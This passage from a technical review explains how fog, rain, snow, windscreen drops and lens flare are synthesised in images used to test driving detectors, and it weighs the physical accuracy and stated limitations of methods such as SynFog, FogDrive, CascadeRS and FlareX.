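Artificial fog also leaves less noise in a photograph than real fog does. The equation multiplies the clear photograph, including its noise, by t and then adds smooth airlight, so noise shrinks along with contrast. Apart from rounding errors, a detector could recover the clear scene by stretching the contrast. In real fog, the light loses contrast before it reaches the sensor, which then adds noise at full strength. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows that stretching the contrast of real foggy photographs reveals more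 noise when the fog is denser. A detector may therefore find an object in artificial fog that noise would hide in real fog of the same density.

### Uneven fog, lamps and droplets

The equation assumes that β is the same everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks and often changes with height. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* describes FoHIS, a method that varies β with height and with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics. It then adds up β along each line of sight instead of multiplying one value by the distance. If β averages 0.030 per metre across the scene but 0.045 in the bank between the camera and a pedestrian 50 metres away, 11 percent of the pedestrian's light reaches the camera instead of 22 percent.

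Sakaridis and colleagues argue that uniform fog is a good substitute for uneven fog as long as the transmission is accurate. That may be true for a score averaged over many images, but it is less convincing for a test of whether a car detects a particular pedestrian in time. The real recordings by Ding and colleagues include a drive into fog that suddenly thickens.

The method can also estimate the density of real fog by using the equation in reverse. As a car approaches a landmark, the landmark's brightness moves away from that of the airlight and towards the brightness it would have without fog. The program tracks many landmarks over a range of distances and finds the β and A that best fit all the curves of brightness against distance. On artificial sequences, where the correct β is known, the typical error was 9 to 21 percent, depending on the dataset. The error on real roads could not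 be measured because the correct β was unknown.

A bigger simplification is that every slice of fog adds the same amount of light. Jin, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Image Dehazing by NeRF*, set the simple equation beside the radiative transfer equation, which follows light in all directions. For droplets that scatter light but absorb almost none, it reads

dL/dx = −βL + β ∫ p(θ) L(θ) dω

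The integral adds up the light arriving at a point from every direction. The phase function p(θ) is the share of that light that scatters through the angle θ into the line of sight. If the integral has the same value A everywhere, the result is the simple fog equation.

The simple equation is a fair approximation under an overcast sky but fails near a street lamp. Droplets close to the lamp receive far more light than others and scatter some of it towards the camera, which produces a glow. The simple equation only makes the lamp dimmer and greyer. Sakaridis and colleagues themselves warn that assuming a constant airlight is generally valid only by day. Solving the full equation takes much more computation, because the light at each point depends on the light at all the others.

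Droplet size also matters, because it affects the phase function. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. For one type of dense fog, they calculated the light scattered back to the sensor twice, once from the optical range alone and once from the droplet sizes. The extinction was practically identical, but the second calculation gave 18 times as much returning light. The factor of 18 should be treated with caution, because the paper pairs an optical range of 40 metres with an extinction of 0.029 per metre, while that range implies 0.075 (ln 20 / 40). Droplet size also matters for cameras, at least at night, because two fogs with the same optical range can send back different amounts of light from a car's own headlights.

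### SynFog: from the lamp to the finished picture

Xie and colleagues built the SynFog dataset by simulating both how fog scatters light and how a camera records it. They rendered 500 street scenes with volumetric path tracing, in which a program follows many random light paths. On each path, light travels some distance through the fog, meets a droplet and continues in a new direction. The denser the fog, the shorter these distances are on average. The program averages over many paths to calculate the brightness of a pixel, including the glow around lamps and light that the road reflects into the fog.

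The program draws the new directions from a standard phase function:

p(θ) = (1 − g²) / [4π (1 + g² − 2g cos θ)^(3/2)]

With g = 0, light scatters equally in all directions. SynFog uses g = 0.87, so its fog scatters about a thousand times as much light straight ahead as at right angles. Xie and colleagues chose this value empirically and used it for all their fog, so the dataset does not represent differences in droplet size.

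The light then passes through a simulated camera. The lens blurs it slightly and darkens the corners, the sensor adds noise based on measurements from a mobile phone, and the processor balances the colours and applies the gamma curve. Because the fog comes first, it reduces contrast before the sensor adds noise, as in a real photograph. Each scene has versions in clear air and at three fog densities, both with daylight only and with street lamps and headlights added.

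To check the method, the team filled a glass box 1.5 metres long with mist, photographed a colour chart in it and rendered a virtual copy. As the mist thickened, the path-traced colours followed the real ones, while those from the simple equation did not. But the box was dark and lit by lamps, conditions the simple equation does not cover. The result therefore supports path tracing for fog at night but provides little evidence about fog by day.

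Path tracing is slow, which Xie and colleagues say is why SynFog is smaller than other artificial fog datasets. Its benefit for vision models is also uncertain. The team trained a defogging network on the same scenes with each kind of fog, then tested a detector on real photographs that the network had defogged. Training with path-traced fog raised the detector's score from 59.7 to 69.7 percent on one set of photographs, but on another set the score was 55.3 percent with either kind of fog.

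### FogDrive: the same scene at three densities

Recent driving datasets often keep the simple equation but apply it to rendered scenes, where every distance is known and none has to be filled in or estimated. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) did this for 25,000 street scenes in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*. *FogDrive* reuses their fog program on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, which stores depth in steps of less than a millimetre.

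FogDrive has 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, with about 133,000 frames from each of four cameras. Each frame comes in four versions, one in clear air and three in fog of different densities. The table compares these densities with those of the two older datasets.

| Extinction (per metre) | Optical range | Light kept over 50 m | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | Foggy Cityscapes, SynFog |
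| 0.010 | 300 m | 61% | Foggy Cityscapes, SynFog |
| 0.018 | 165 m | 41% | FogDrive |
| 0.020 | 150 m | 37% | Foggy Cityscapes, SynFog |
| 0.030 | 100 m | 22% | Foggy Cityscapes, FogDrive |
| 0.060 | 50 m | 5% | Foggy Cityscapes, FogDrive |

SynFog models scattering in the most detail, but it doesn't include fog with visibility below 150 metres. Images of thicker fog, where light scatters more often on its way to the camera, come only from the simple equation.

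*FogDrive* uses these aligned images to test a detector trained in clear weather. As the fog thickens, the detector's mean average precision falls from 0.692 in clear air to 0.561, 0.459 and then 0.272. Most of the loss comes from missed vehicles, as recall drops from 0.623 to 0.253. The dataset has no pedestrians or cyclists, so it cannot show at what density a detector begins to miss them.

A detector trained on the middle density scored 0.716 in that same fog, better than the clear-weather detector did in clear air. FogDrive attributes this to the fog simplifying the background while, at an optical range of 100 metres, hiding none of the labelled vehicles. The detector may also have learned to infer distance from the fog, because fog computed from exact depth changes each pixel according to its distance. Real fog also contains this clue, but its uneven density and the sensor's noise make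 it less reliable. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. If the second is right, the detector would lose part of its advantage on the road.

Half of the scenes are set at night, and FogDrive uses the same equation for them. Fog is bright near a street lamp but dark away from it, so no single airlight value fits the whole image. The night images still have exact distances and a stated density, but a detector's failures on them are weaker evidence about real fog than failures on the daytime images.

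## How are rain, snow and drops on the lens put into an image?

Fog can be described by one equation, but rain has several visual effects, and most methods reproduce only some of them. Distant drops merge into a haze, while nearby drops leave streaks. Drops on the lens or windscreen distort what is behind them. Wet ground reflects cars and lamps, the sky is dark, and tyres throw up spray. *Artist Directable Real Time Rain Rendering in City Environments* (2006), a guide for game developers, adds splashes and drops falling from the edges of objects.

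These effects don't always occur together. A road stays wet after the rain has stopped, and a wiper clears the glass while rain is still falling. Testers therefore need to control each effect separately.

### Haze from distant drops

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) introduced a widely used physical method for adding rain to photographs, and *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) extended it. The method needs a clear photograph, the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and a rain rate in millimetres per hour. Moderate rain is about 10 mm/h and heavy rain is more than 50 mm/h.

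The program treats every drop that would cover less than one pixel as haze. This applies to nearly all of them. For the camera used in KITTI, only 1.24 percent of the drops in 50 mm/h rain cover a pixel or more. The share of an object's light that gets through the haze is

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rain rate and d the distance. As in the fog equation, the haze also adds scattered daylight, whose brightness the program estimates from the photograph.

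Tremblay and colleagues took this model from *A multiscale model for rain rendering in real-time* (Weber, Jolivet and colleagues, 2015) and do not give the unit of d beside the equation. *Review of Calculations of Extinction for Visible and Infrared Wavelengths in Rain* (Miers, 1983), a US Army report, lists 0.312 R^0.67 as the extinction per kilometre, so d has to be in kilometres. In rain falling at 50 mm/h, the extinction is 4.3 per kilometre, and 65 percent of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches the camera. If a programmer entered the distance in metres, the exponent would be −429 and the object would not be visible in the image.

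The table applies the formula to the rain rates that Tremblay and colleagues used.

| Rain rate | Optical range | Light kept over 50 m | Light kept over 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h | 3.3 km | 96% | 91% |
| 25 mm/h | 1.1 km | 87% | 76% |
| 50 mm/h | 700 m | 81% | 65% |
| 100 mm/h | 440 m | 71% | 51% |
| 200 mm/h | 280 m | 58% | 34% |

Outside the tropics, rain of 200 mm/h usually lasts only a few minutes. Even rain this heavy produces a thinner haze than FogDrive's lightest fog, which has an optical range of 165 metres.

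The standard formula assumes a particular mix of drop sizes, but the same amount of water blocks more light as many small drops than as a few large ones. Miers gives an extinction per kilometre of 0.51 R^0.63 for drizzle, 0.32 R^0.63 for widespread rain and 0.16 R^0.63 for thunderstorms. With the thunderstorm formula, 83 percent of the light gets through 100 metres of rain at 50 mm/h, compared with 65 percent with the standard formula. Very heavy rain often comes from thunderstorms, so the standard formula probably makes the haze too thick in the most severe images of a series.

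Using a single rain rate for the whole image is another simplification. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* argues that rain on a test track varies along a car's path, so the intensity measured at one fixed point does not describe the rain the car meets.

### Drawing the streaks

The program draws the larger, closer drops one at a time. A simulator calculates the path of every drop at least 1 millimetre across, since smaller ones are unlikely to be visible. It uses drop sizes measured in Ottawa and accounts for the car's speed, so the streaks slant as they would when seen from a moving car. For each drop, it returns the position at the start and end of the exposure.

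Each streak's appearance comes from a library of images by Garg and Nayar, who studied how rain looks on camera. The library contains 20 streaks, each in 10 versions to account for the wobble of falling drops. The program picks the streak closest in size to the simulated drop, chooses a version at random, and warps the image so that its ends match the ends of the drop's path.

It then sets the streak's brightness. A raindrop acts as a very wide lens that gathers light from an angle of about 165 degrees, while a typical camera covers 70 to 100. Some of the light in the drop therefore comes from outside the photograph. The program estimates the missing surroundings by stretching the photograph over a sphere, and multiplies the streak by

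0.94 F + 0.06 E

where F is the average brightness of the part of the sphere that the drop refracts, and E is the average of the entire sphere, which the drop reflects. If F is 0.50 and E is 0.40, the result is 0.494. Tremblay and colleagues compared streaks lit by estimated surroundings with streaks lit by real panoramas. The two looked alike, although the estimated light was less accurate when the surroundings differed from one side to the other.

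After blurring the streak to match the camera's focus, the program blends it with the hazy photograph:

I = (1 − α τ₁ / T) · I_haze + S · τ₁ / τ₀

Here T is the exposure time, τ₁ is the time the drop covers a given pixel, τ₀ is the corresponding time in the library image, S is the streak and α is its opacity in that image. The first term dims the background for the part of the exposure when the drop covers it. The second term adds the drop's light, corrected for the difference in exposure between the library image and the photograph.

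Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) use a simpler model in *GSRAIN*. They fitted a formula for falling speed to measured rain. For example, it gives 5.7 metres per second for a 2-millimetre drop, which therefore takes 0.35 milliseconds to fall by its own diameter. In a 5-millisecond exposure, the drop leaves a streak 29 millimetres long that replaces about 7 percent of the background's light. With a drop brightness of 0.494, a dark coat of brightness 0.10 rises to 0.13 where the streak crosses it, while a wall of brightness 0.50 hardly changes. This fits real photographs, in which streaks are visible only against darker backgrounds.

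With an exposure of 2 milliseconds, the same drop leaves a streak 11 millimetres long that replaces 17 percent of the light. The same rain therefore looks different in images taken with different exposure times, so a tester needs to know the exposure time of the camera under test. Tremblay and colleagues used 2 milliseconds for KITTI but had to assume 5 milliseconds for their other two datasets.

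Most of the streaks are within a few metres of the camera. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 2-millimetre drop covers a full pixel only up to a distance of 2 metres. Tremblay and colleagues calculate that 98.7 percent of the drops they consider in 50 mm/h rain are within 4 metres. Their program switches abruptly from streaks to haze when drops become smaller than one pixel, which they list as a limitation. In Wang and colleagues' model, the streaks fade with distance before they turn into haze.

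Finally, the program restores the average brightness of the original photograph, as automatic exposure would. It does not make the sky overcast, and sunlit streets keep their shadows, as they do when fog is added. The calculation is also slow, taking about two minutes per image on one processor core for rain at 100 mm/h, or more than 100 hours for the 2,995 street photographs from Cityscapes.

Rendering the whole scene removes the need to guess the surroundings. *Learning from Rendering* (2025) describes street scenes built in Blender, a 3D graphics program, where the scene's own lamps light streaks from the same library. The images are used to train a model that generates extreme rain.

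### Wet roads and dark skies

The physical method leaves the road looking dry, so Tremblay and colleagues added wetness with CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate one kind of picture into another. They trained it on 19,685 clear and 5,419 rainy images from the driving dataset nuScenes. One network turns clear images into rainy ones and another does the reverse. Other networks learn to detect translated images, and training adjusts the translators until their output is hard to distinguish from real images. None of the clear images has a matching rainy one, so training also requires that an image translated into rain and back resemble the original.

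The translated images have dark skies and convincingly wet streets, but they also reproduce peculiarities of the training set. The rainy photographs in nuScenes show out-of-focus drops on the lens and no visible falling rain. The network therefore adds no convincing falling rain, and it blurs the whole image because it cannot separate the lens drops from the scene. In one example, the road reflects a pole that does not exist. Users also cannot set the rain rate.

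The team's hybrid method first translates the photograph into a rainy scene and then adds physics-based haze and streaks. The translated image is darker, so the program estimates less light and the streaks match the darker scene. Adding haze and streaks separately restores some control over the rain, but the translated image already shows rain of an unknown intensity. A hybrid series labelled from 0 to 200 mm/h therefore starts with a wet street rather than clear weather, and the labels describe only the added haze and streaks.

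To compare the methods, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked in 42 images, six of each kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, the learned images 0.68, the hybrid 0.52 and the physical method 0.44. Three earlier methods scored between 0.08 and 0.30. In a follow-up with 52 of the participants, falling rain and wetness were the main features that made real photographs convincing. The learned images showed wetness but little falling rain, and the physical images did the opposite.

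People rated the learned method's images highest even though it had invented objects and could not control the rain. A false reflection barely matters to someone judging the general look of a picture, but a detector might report it as a real pole. The ratings also depend on the study. In Halder and colleagues' earlier survey of 35 people, the physical method scored 0.57 and real photographs 0.78. The physical method may have scored better there because the survey included no learned images, although the two studies also differed in their participants and pictures.

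*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to make the road look wet. Its program, CascadeRS, estimates the distance to each pixel and finds the ground, then adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks in that order. It needs no rainy photographs for training, and the user can control each effect.

To make reflections, the program finds the highest row of pixels that contains ground, flips the picture about that row, blurs the result and blends it into the road. On a long, flat street, this row is close to the horizon, so the flip is roughly right for the sky and distant buildings, but not for a nearby pedestrian. For example, if the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall and 20 metres away has feet 70 pixels below the horizon and the top of the head about 18 pixels above it. In a mirror-smooth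 road, the pedestrian's reflection would start at the feet and end about 158 pixels below the horizon. The flip puts the reflected head about 18 pixels below the horizon, in the middle of the pedestrian's own body, and the road in front of the feet reflects whatever is above the pedestrian. A detector that mistakes a person's reflection for a second person might therefore pass this test and fail on a real wet road.

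The program places puddles using the same kind of smooth random pattern that FoHIS uses for uneven fog. Wherever the pattern exceeds a threshold on the ground, the program adds a puddle with a sharper, rippled reflection. Real water collects in the low parts of a road, but the program has no data on where those are. The program also adds a thin mist near the ground. This is its closest effect to spray, but the mist follows the ground instead of trailing behind moving vehicles.

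The streaks come in ten layers, from near to far. Each layer appears only on pixels whose distance falls within its range, so the bold streaks of the nearest layers cover nearby objects but never a distant pedestrian. In real rain, the closest drops also fall in front of distant objects.

In a survey of 77 people, Tijink and colleagues compared CascadeRS with other methods, including TPSeNCE, a learned method. About 61 percent of the ratings for CascadeRS and 60 percent of those for TPSeNCE were in the top two of five categories. The team had first discarded TPSeNCE images with visible errors, such as puddles in the wrong place, so the close ratings overstate TPSeNCE's quality. When participants ranked the methods directly, CascadeRS was clearly ahead.

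*GSRAIN* is also a hybrid. It adds physically modelled drops and a learned wet look to a 3D reconstruction of a real street. Wang and colleagues calibrated the drops with measured rain from 0 to 13 mm/h. These measurements are a better basis for a severity series than an extrapolated formula, but they stop well below heavy rain. A separate model produces the wet look, so the rain rate controls only the drops and their haze, and the road can look equally wet at 1 and 13 mm/h.

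### Drops on the glass

von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2018), in *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification*, concluded from their own investigation that falling rain doesn't affect object detection unless it is extremely heavy. They modelled drops resting on the windscreen instead, which can cover much more of the picture.

Their program turns a pair of stereo photographs into a cloud of up to two million coloured points in space. It places drops on a virtual windscreen, each shaped like a slice cut from a sphere. For every pixel that a drop covers, the program follows a ray from the camera into the water and out through the curved surface. The ray bends at each boundary according to Snell's law:

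n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

The angles are measured from a line perpendicular to the surface, and n is the refractive index, which is 1 for air and about 1.33 for water. For example, a ray that enters the water at 30 degrees continues at 22 degrees. Some rays reflect off the inside of the drop and reach the road, so the top of the drop is dark.

The pixel takes the colour of the point closest to the outgoing ray. Distant points are further apart than near ones, so a ray that narrowly misses a traffic sign on its way to the sky may pass closer to a point on the sign than to any point in the sky. To correct for this, the program divides each point's distance from the ray by its distance from the camera. To check the method, the team used it to render an entire photograph without drops. The result differed significantly from the original only at the edges between near and far objects.

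A ray leaving the drop can also point towards something outside the photograph. The search still returns the nearest recorded point, so the drop shows that point's colour instead of the missing surroundings.

The last step blurs the drops, because the camera focuses on the road, not the glass. Drops blur much more when the glass is closer to the lens. Suppose a camera has an aperture 3 millimetres wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and is focused far away. A 3-millimetre drop 30 centimetres from the lens is 10 pixels wide before blurring, and the blur spreads each of its points over 10 pixels. At 5 centimetres, both widths are 60 pixels. A drop narrower than the aperture never completely hides a distant object, because some of the object's light passes around it.

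In their example, von Bernuth and colleagues put the glass 30 centimetres from the camera and gave the drops an average radius of 1.5 millimetres. A tester whose camera sits closer to the windscreen would need to shorten this distance, or the drops would look too small and too sharp.

The drop's height also needs checking, because it determines how strongly the drop bends light. The paper gives the height as the diameter times tan(θ/2), where θ is the angle at which the water meets the glass, about 87 degrees, but the correct formula for a slice of a sphere uses the radius. For a drop with a radius of 1.5 millimetres, the printed formula gives a height of 2.8 millimetres instead of 1.4. This may be only a misprint, but a program that followed it would produce drops that bulge far too much.

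The simulated drops don't sag, merge or run down the glass as real drops do on a sloping windscreen. Even so, they lowered one detector's average precision by 4 percentage points for pedestrians and by less than 1 point for cars. *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations* (Volk, Müller and colleagues) combines drops on the windscreen with falling rain and a darker image.

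### Falling snow and snow cover

Falling snow is optically simpler than rain. *Realistic real time rain rendering* points out that a raindrop shows a distorted picture of its surroundings, while a snowflake can be treated as opaque and matt. A program can therefore draw a snowflake as a small white shape without working out what light passes through it.

von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2019), in *Simulating Photo-Realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images for Enhanced CNN Training*, start from a snowfall rate R in millimetres per hour. The mass of snow in the air, in grams per cubic metre, is 0.47 R in ordinary snowfall and 0.30 R in dense snow. Dividing by the average mass of a flake gives the number of flakes. At 2 mm/h, a cubic metre of air holds 0.94 grams of snow.

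The paper gives the mass of a flake as 0.2 grams, which would mean about five flakes per cubic metre. But a flake that heavy would melt into a drop 7 millimetres across. The intended value is probably 0.2 milligrams, which gives 4,700 flakes per cubic metre. Anyone who reuses the printed figure would simulate about a thousandth of the flakes that the snowfall rate implies.

The flakes' diameters follow an exponential distribution, in which large flakes are rare but become more common as the snowfall gets heavier. The program draws thin flakes as flat rectangles bearing a picture of a snowflake, and thick clumps as three such rectangles at right angles. It rotates each one randomly and scatters them through a box of air in front of the camera. Beyond the box, where single flakes are too small to distinguish, a fog-like haze replaces them. Every pixel of the photograph also has a position in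 space, so a car can hide the flakes behind it.

The program moves each flake according to gravity, wind, random turbulence and the car's motion. It blurs the flakes by averaging 30 moments within the exposure. At 50 km/h, a car travels 23 centimetres during the default exposure of 16.7 milliseconds, while a flake falling at 1 metre per second drops less than 2 centimetres. Most of the blur therefore comes from the car's motion, which makes a flake's trail longer near the edge of the picture than in the middle.

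von Bernuth and colleagues also photographed real snowfall and adjusted the simulation by hand until it looked similar. The match shows that the program can imitate the look of falling snow. It does not confirm the link between the snowfall rate and the number of flakes, because the team chose the settings by eye.

The method puts no snow on the ground, so a street photographed in summer stays bare in a snowstorm. Von Bernuth and colleagues describe an early method for adding snow cover, which paints a pixel white if it shows something closer to the camera than the pixel above it does. On a flat road, each pixel shows a point slightly closer than the one above, so the road turns white. An upright wall keeps its colour because its pixels are all at about the same depth. The rule also whitens the tops of objects that stand in front of something else.

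Von Bernuth and colleagues call the results interesting but unrealistic. The rule cannot distinguish open ground from ground under a bridge, and it gives the snow no depth, so kerbs keep their shape and parked cars keep their height. In a fully modelled scene, a program can calculate where snow would settle, but a single photograph does not show which surfaces have shelter above them.

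## How are sun glare, lens flare and reflections simulated, and do they match the real thing?

Much of the glare from a low sun or a headlight arises inside the camera, whereas fog, rain and snow act on light before it gets there. A tester simulating glare therefore has to model the lens as well as the scene. The sun or headlight is also so much brighter than the rest of the scene that an ordinary photograph cannot record its brightness.

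### What a bright light does to a picture

Engineers use "glare" and "flare" for several different effects, and *Image Flare measurement according to ISO 18844* (2016) calls the terminology a mess. The simplest effect is saturation, in which a pixel reaches its maximum value and the sun looks no brighter than a white van. In some sensors, the excess charge also spills into neighbouring pixels, which is called blooming.

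Other effects arise in the lens. Veiling glare is stray light that spreads across the picture and reduces contrast in its dark areas. Ghosts are spots of light, often shaped like the aperture, that appear some distance from the source. Bodonyi and Kunkli (2023), in *Efficient tile-based rendering of lens flare ghosts*, distinguish ghosts from starbursts, the star-shaped patterns around the source. Starbursts form when light diffracts, or bends slightly, at the edges of the aperture and at obstacles such as dust.

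Dirt, scratches and drops on the windscreen scatter light before it enters the lens. A wet road or a window can also reflect the sun like a mirror. A better lens can weaken or remove a ghost, but even a perfect lens would show this reflection because it is part of the scene.

### How bright a ghost can be

A ray that reflects off one lens surface travels away from the sensor. A second reflection sends it back towards the sensor, but it lands in the wrong place. Each pair of surfaces can therefore produce one ghost. A lens with five separate components has ten surfaces where air meets glass, so it has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.

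For light that hits a surface at a right angle, the share that reflects is

R = ((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices on the two sides. Between air (1) and glass (1.5), this is 4 percent. Imatest, a company that sells camera-testing software, cites 0.4 percent for the best anti-reflective coatings and considers 0.5 percent more realistic over a range of angles. Two reflections at 0.5 percent leave 0.005², or 0.0025 percent of the light. Without coatings, the ghost would be 64 times as bright.

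If a ghost were as sharp as the sun's own image, 0.0025 percent of the sun's light would make it about 25 times as bright as the road. A level matte white surface would look as bright as the sun's disc if the whole sky were that bright, but the disc is only about half a degree across. When the sun is 15 degrees above the horizon, its light makes the white surface about 5.6 millionths as bright as the disc, and asphalt that reflects 10 percent of the light about 0.56 millionths as bright. The rest of the sky adds some light, so the sun is roughly a million times as bright as the road.

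Most ghosts are out of focus, however, which spreads the same light over a larger area. Lee and Eisemann (2013), in *Practical Real-Time Lens-Flare Rendering*, scale each ghost's brightness by its size on the sensor. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sun is about 9 pixels wide, which gives these estimates:

| Width of the ghost | Added light, relative to the road |
|---|---|
| 9 pixels (in focus) | 25 |
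| 50 pixels | 0.9 |
| 100 pixels | 0.2 |
| 300 pixels | 0.02 |

A lens flare ghost 50 pixels wide adds almost as much light as the road, while one 300 pixels wide is barely visible against a sunlit street. An oncoming headlight can also produce visible ghosts at night, because the road is dark.

The amount of stray light a lens produces depends on more than its number of surfaces. Imatest measures veiling glare by photographing a black hole in a white field and dividing the light recorded in the hole by that recorded from the field. A Canon lens with five components scored 0.29 percent, and so did a Sigma zoom with 14 components and 378 pairs of surfaces, although the Sigma had a lens hood. A cheap zoom with nine components scored 0.63 percent. These figures come from processed images, which Imatest considers less reliable than raw data.

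Glass in front of the lens also affects glare. In raw images from another zoom lens, a simple filter raised veiling glare from 0.39 to 0.56 percent. A windscreen is an extra sheet of glass too, so a measurement of the bare camera probably understates the glare in a car.

### Tracing rays through the lens

The most detailed simulations follow light through a model of the lens. *Physically-Based Real-Time Lens Flare Rendering* (Hullin, Eisemann and colleagues, 2011) introduced a fast version that includes coatings, lens aberrations and imperfections. The method starts with the lens prescription, a table of the curvature, thickness and glass of each element, which is available from patents for some lenses.

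Bodonyi and Kunkli explain that the program lists the pairs of surfaces that can produce a ghost and sends a sparse grid of parallel rays through the lens for each pair. At every surface, it calculates the ray's new direction and how much energy reflects or passes through. It discards rays that hit the housing or the aperture blades, then fills in the gaps between the remaining rays to draw the ghost. The ghost's position, shape and colour therefore change correctly as the sun moves, at least for the lens in the table.

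To save time, the program ignores paths with more than two reflections and pairs of reflecting surfaces on opposite sides of the aperture. In the Heliar lens that Lee and Eisemann use as an example, this leaves 13 of 28 pairs, counting the surfaces where two pieces of glass are cemented together. The justification for omitting the other 15 is that the aperture blocks most of their light, but this is less certain for a camera with a wide aperture.

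Lee and Eisemann simplify the calculation further by describing each ray with two numbers, its height and its angle to the lens axis, and multiplying them by a small matrix for each lens surface. Their method is about 10 to 70 times faster than Hullin and colleagues' method, but it assumes small angles, and the errors become substantial above 10 degrees. Car cameras often have a much wider view, so the sun can easily be 30 degrees from the axis. Lee and Eisemann also compared their images with Hullin and colleagues' renderings, but this doesn't show how well either simulation matches a photograph.

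Speed is no longer a strong reason to accept those errors. Bodonyi and Kunkli traced the ghosts of two lenses at full-HD resolution in 4 and 13 milliseconds. They modelled only flat and spherical lens surfaces, so a tester would have to add formulas for the more complex shapes in some real lenses. The lens prescription of the camera under test may also be a trade secret, and it does not describe fingerprints or dust on the lens.

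### Spreading the light with a measured function

A tester without a prescription can measure how the lens spreads light from a single point and apply the same pattern to every pixel. This pattern is the point spread function, and its faint outer part produces veiling glare. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured it by photographing a small lamp behind cardboard with a 2-millimetre hole. They merged several exposures, the shortest of which had no saturated pixels, and fitted the formula

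g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

where r is the distance from the point in pixels. The first term is the light that lands where it should, and the second is the glare. The four values of p depend on the camera.

To simulate glare, the program spreads the light of every pixel in this way and adds up the results, an operation called convolution. The pattern has to be twice as wide and twice as high as the picture, because a lamp in one corner can brighten the opposite corner. Fourier transforms speed up the calculation, but they treat the picture as if it repeated endlessly, so a sun near the left edge would also cause glare at the right edge. Alam and colleagues prevent this by surrounding the picture with black pixels. This border contains no light, so the simulation leaves out glare from a sun just outside the view.

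The formula is also the same in every direction and everywhere in the picture, so it doesn't produce ghosts or starbursts. Alam and colleagues fitted one function to several cameras and lenses because they wanted to remove glare from many cameras, but a tester needs the function of the camera under test.

### Why an ordinary photograph is not bright enough

Convolution gives the right amount of glare only if the input contains the true brightness of the source. An ordinary photograph stores each colour in 8 bits, as a number from 0 to 255, and everything above a certain brightness becomes 255. If this limit is five times the brightness of the road, and the sun is a million times as bright as the road, the photograph records the sun at 1/200,000 of its true brightness.

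If the lens scatters 0.5 percent of the sun's light evenly over a two-megapixel picture, the real glare adds about 16 percent of the road's brightness to every pixel. The same calculation using the photograph's pixel values adds less than a millionth, which is lost in rounding. A photograph that shows the sun already contains glare from the camera that took it, so a tester who adds the correct amount counts some glare twice.

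More bits help only if the sensor does not saturate. High-dynamic-range sensors have a range of 120 decibels or more, according to Imatest. A range of 120 decibels is a brightness ratio of a million to one, just enough to cover the road and the sun but not the shadows. Alam and colleagues estimate the missing brightness of saturated areas before they remove glare, and a tester who adds glare to a photograph has to do something similar. A rendered scene avoids the problem if the program applies the glare before compressing the picture for display, because the program sets the sun's brightness itself.

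### Flare layers and game effects

Many programs avoid calculating glare from the source and add a ready-made picture of flare instead. The flare is on a black background, and the program adds one or more such layers to a photograph B and cuts off values above the maximum:

I = clip(B + F₁ + F₂ + …)

*FlareX* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main collections of flare layers, which are images of flare that programs add to photos. A 2021 dataset by Wu and colleagues has 2,001 photographed and 3,000 simulated layers, all for daytime scenes. Flare7K has 7,000 layers for night scenes, made with video-effects software. Programs usually move, rotate and stretch the layers at random before adding them, so a small lamp may end up with a huge flare.

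Flare adds light to the picture, so adding the layers is physically reasonable, but as with fog, the program should add amounts of light rather than stored pixel values. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a soft bright patch directly to the stored values of South African dashcam images. The patch adds about 153 of the 255 brightness levels at its centre.

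The simulated flare leaves too much contrast in the picture. If the patch adds 93 levels to both a dark coat with a stored value of 50 and the wall behind it with a value of 100, the coat and wall still differ by 50 levels. Real flare that brightened the coat by the same amount would reduce the difference to about 21. Mots'oehli and colleagues also place the centre of the flare at random in the upper part of the picture. If it falls on a roof with a value of 40, the simulated sun reaches only 193, which is below saturation.

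FlareX improves the layers in two ways. Qu and colleagues made 9,500 of them from 95 types of flare in the 3D program Blender, where the parts of a flare move together when the light source moves. They also adjust the brightness of each flare according to

E = I cos θ / d²

where I is the strength of the source, θ is its angle from the camera's axis and d is its distance, which a neural network estimates from the photograph. This suits headlights and street lamps but not the sun, which is equally bright from either end of a street. If the network puts the sky at five times the picture's average distance, the formula makes a sun flare 25 times too dim.

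Qu and colleagues also rendered 3,000 pairs of images, with and without flare, from 60 complete 3D scenes. These pairs avoid errors in the estimated distance, but their flare still comes from an effects plug-in, not from the prescription of a particular lens. *Robust Glare Detection* (2021) points out that glare looks different across cameras and depends on exposure and shutter speed. A detector's failures on FlareX may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles glare in its own camera.

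Games and driving simulators often draw flare with sprites, small pictures placed along a line from the light source through the centre of the screen. Ghosts in a perfectly symmetrical lens also lie on this line, but artists choose the number, size and spacing of the sprites by eye, and Lee and Eisemann note that the result often looks unrealistic. If a detector mistakes a sprite for a traffic light, the failure may never occur with the real lens.

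### Wet roads, windows and mirrors

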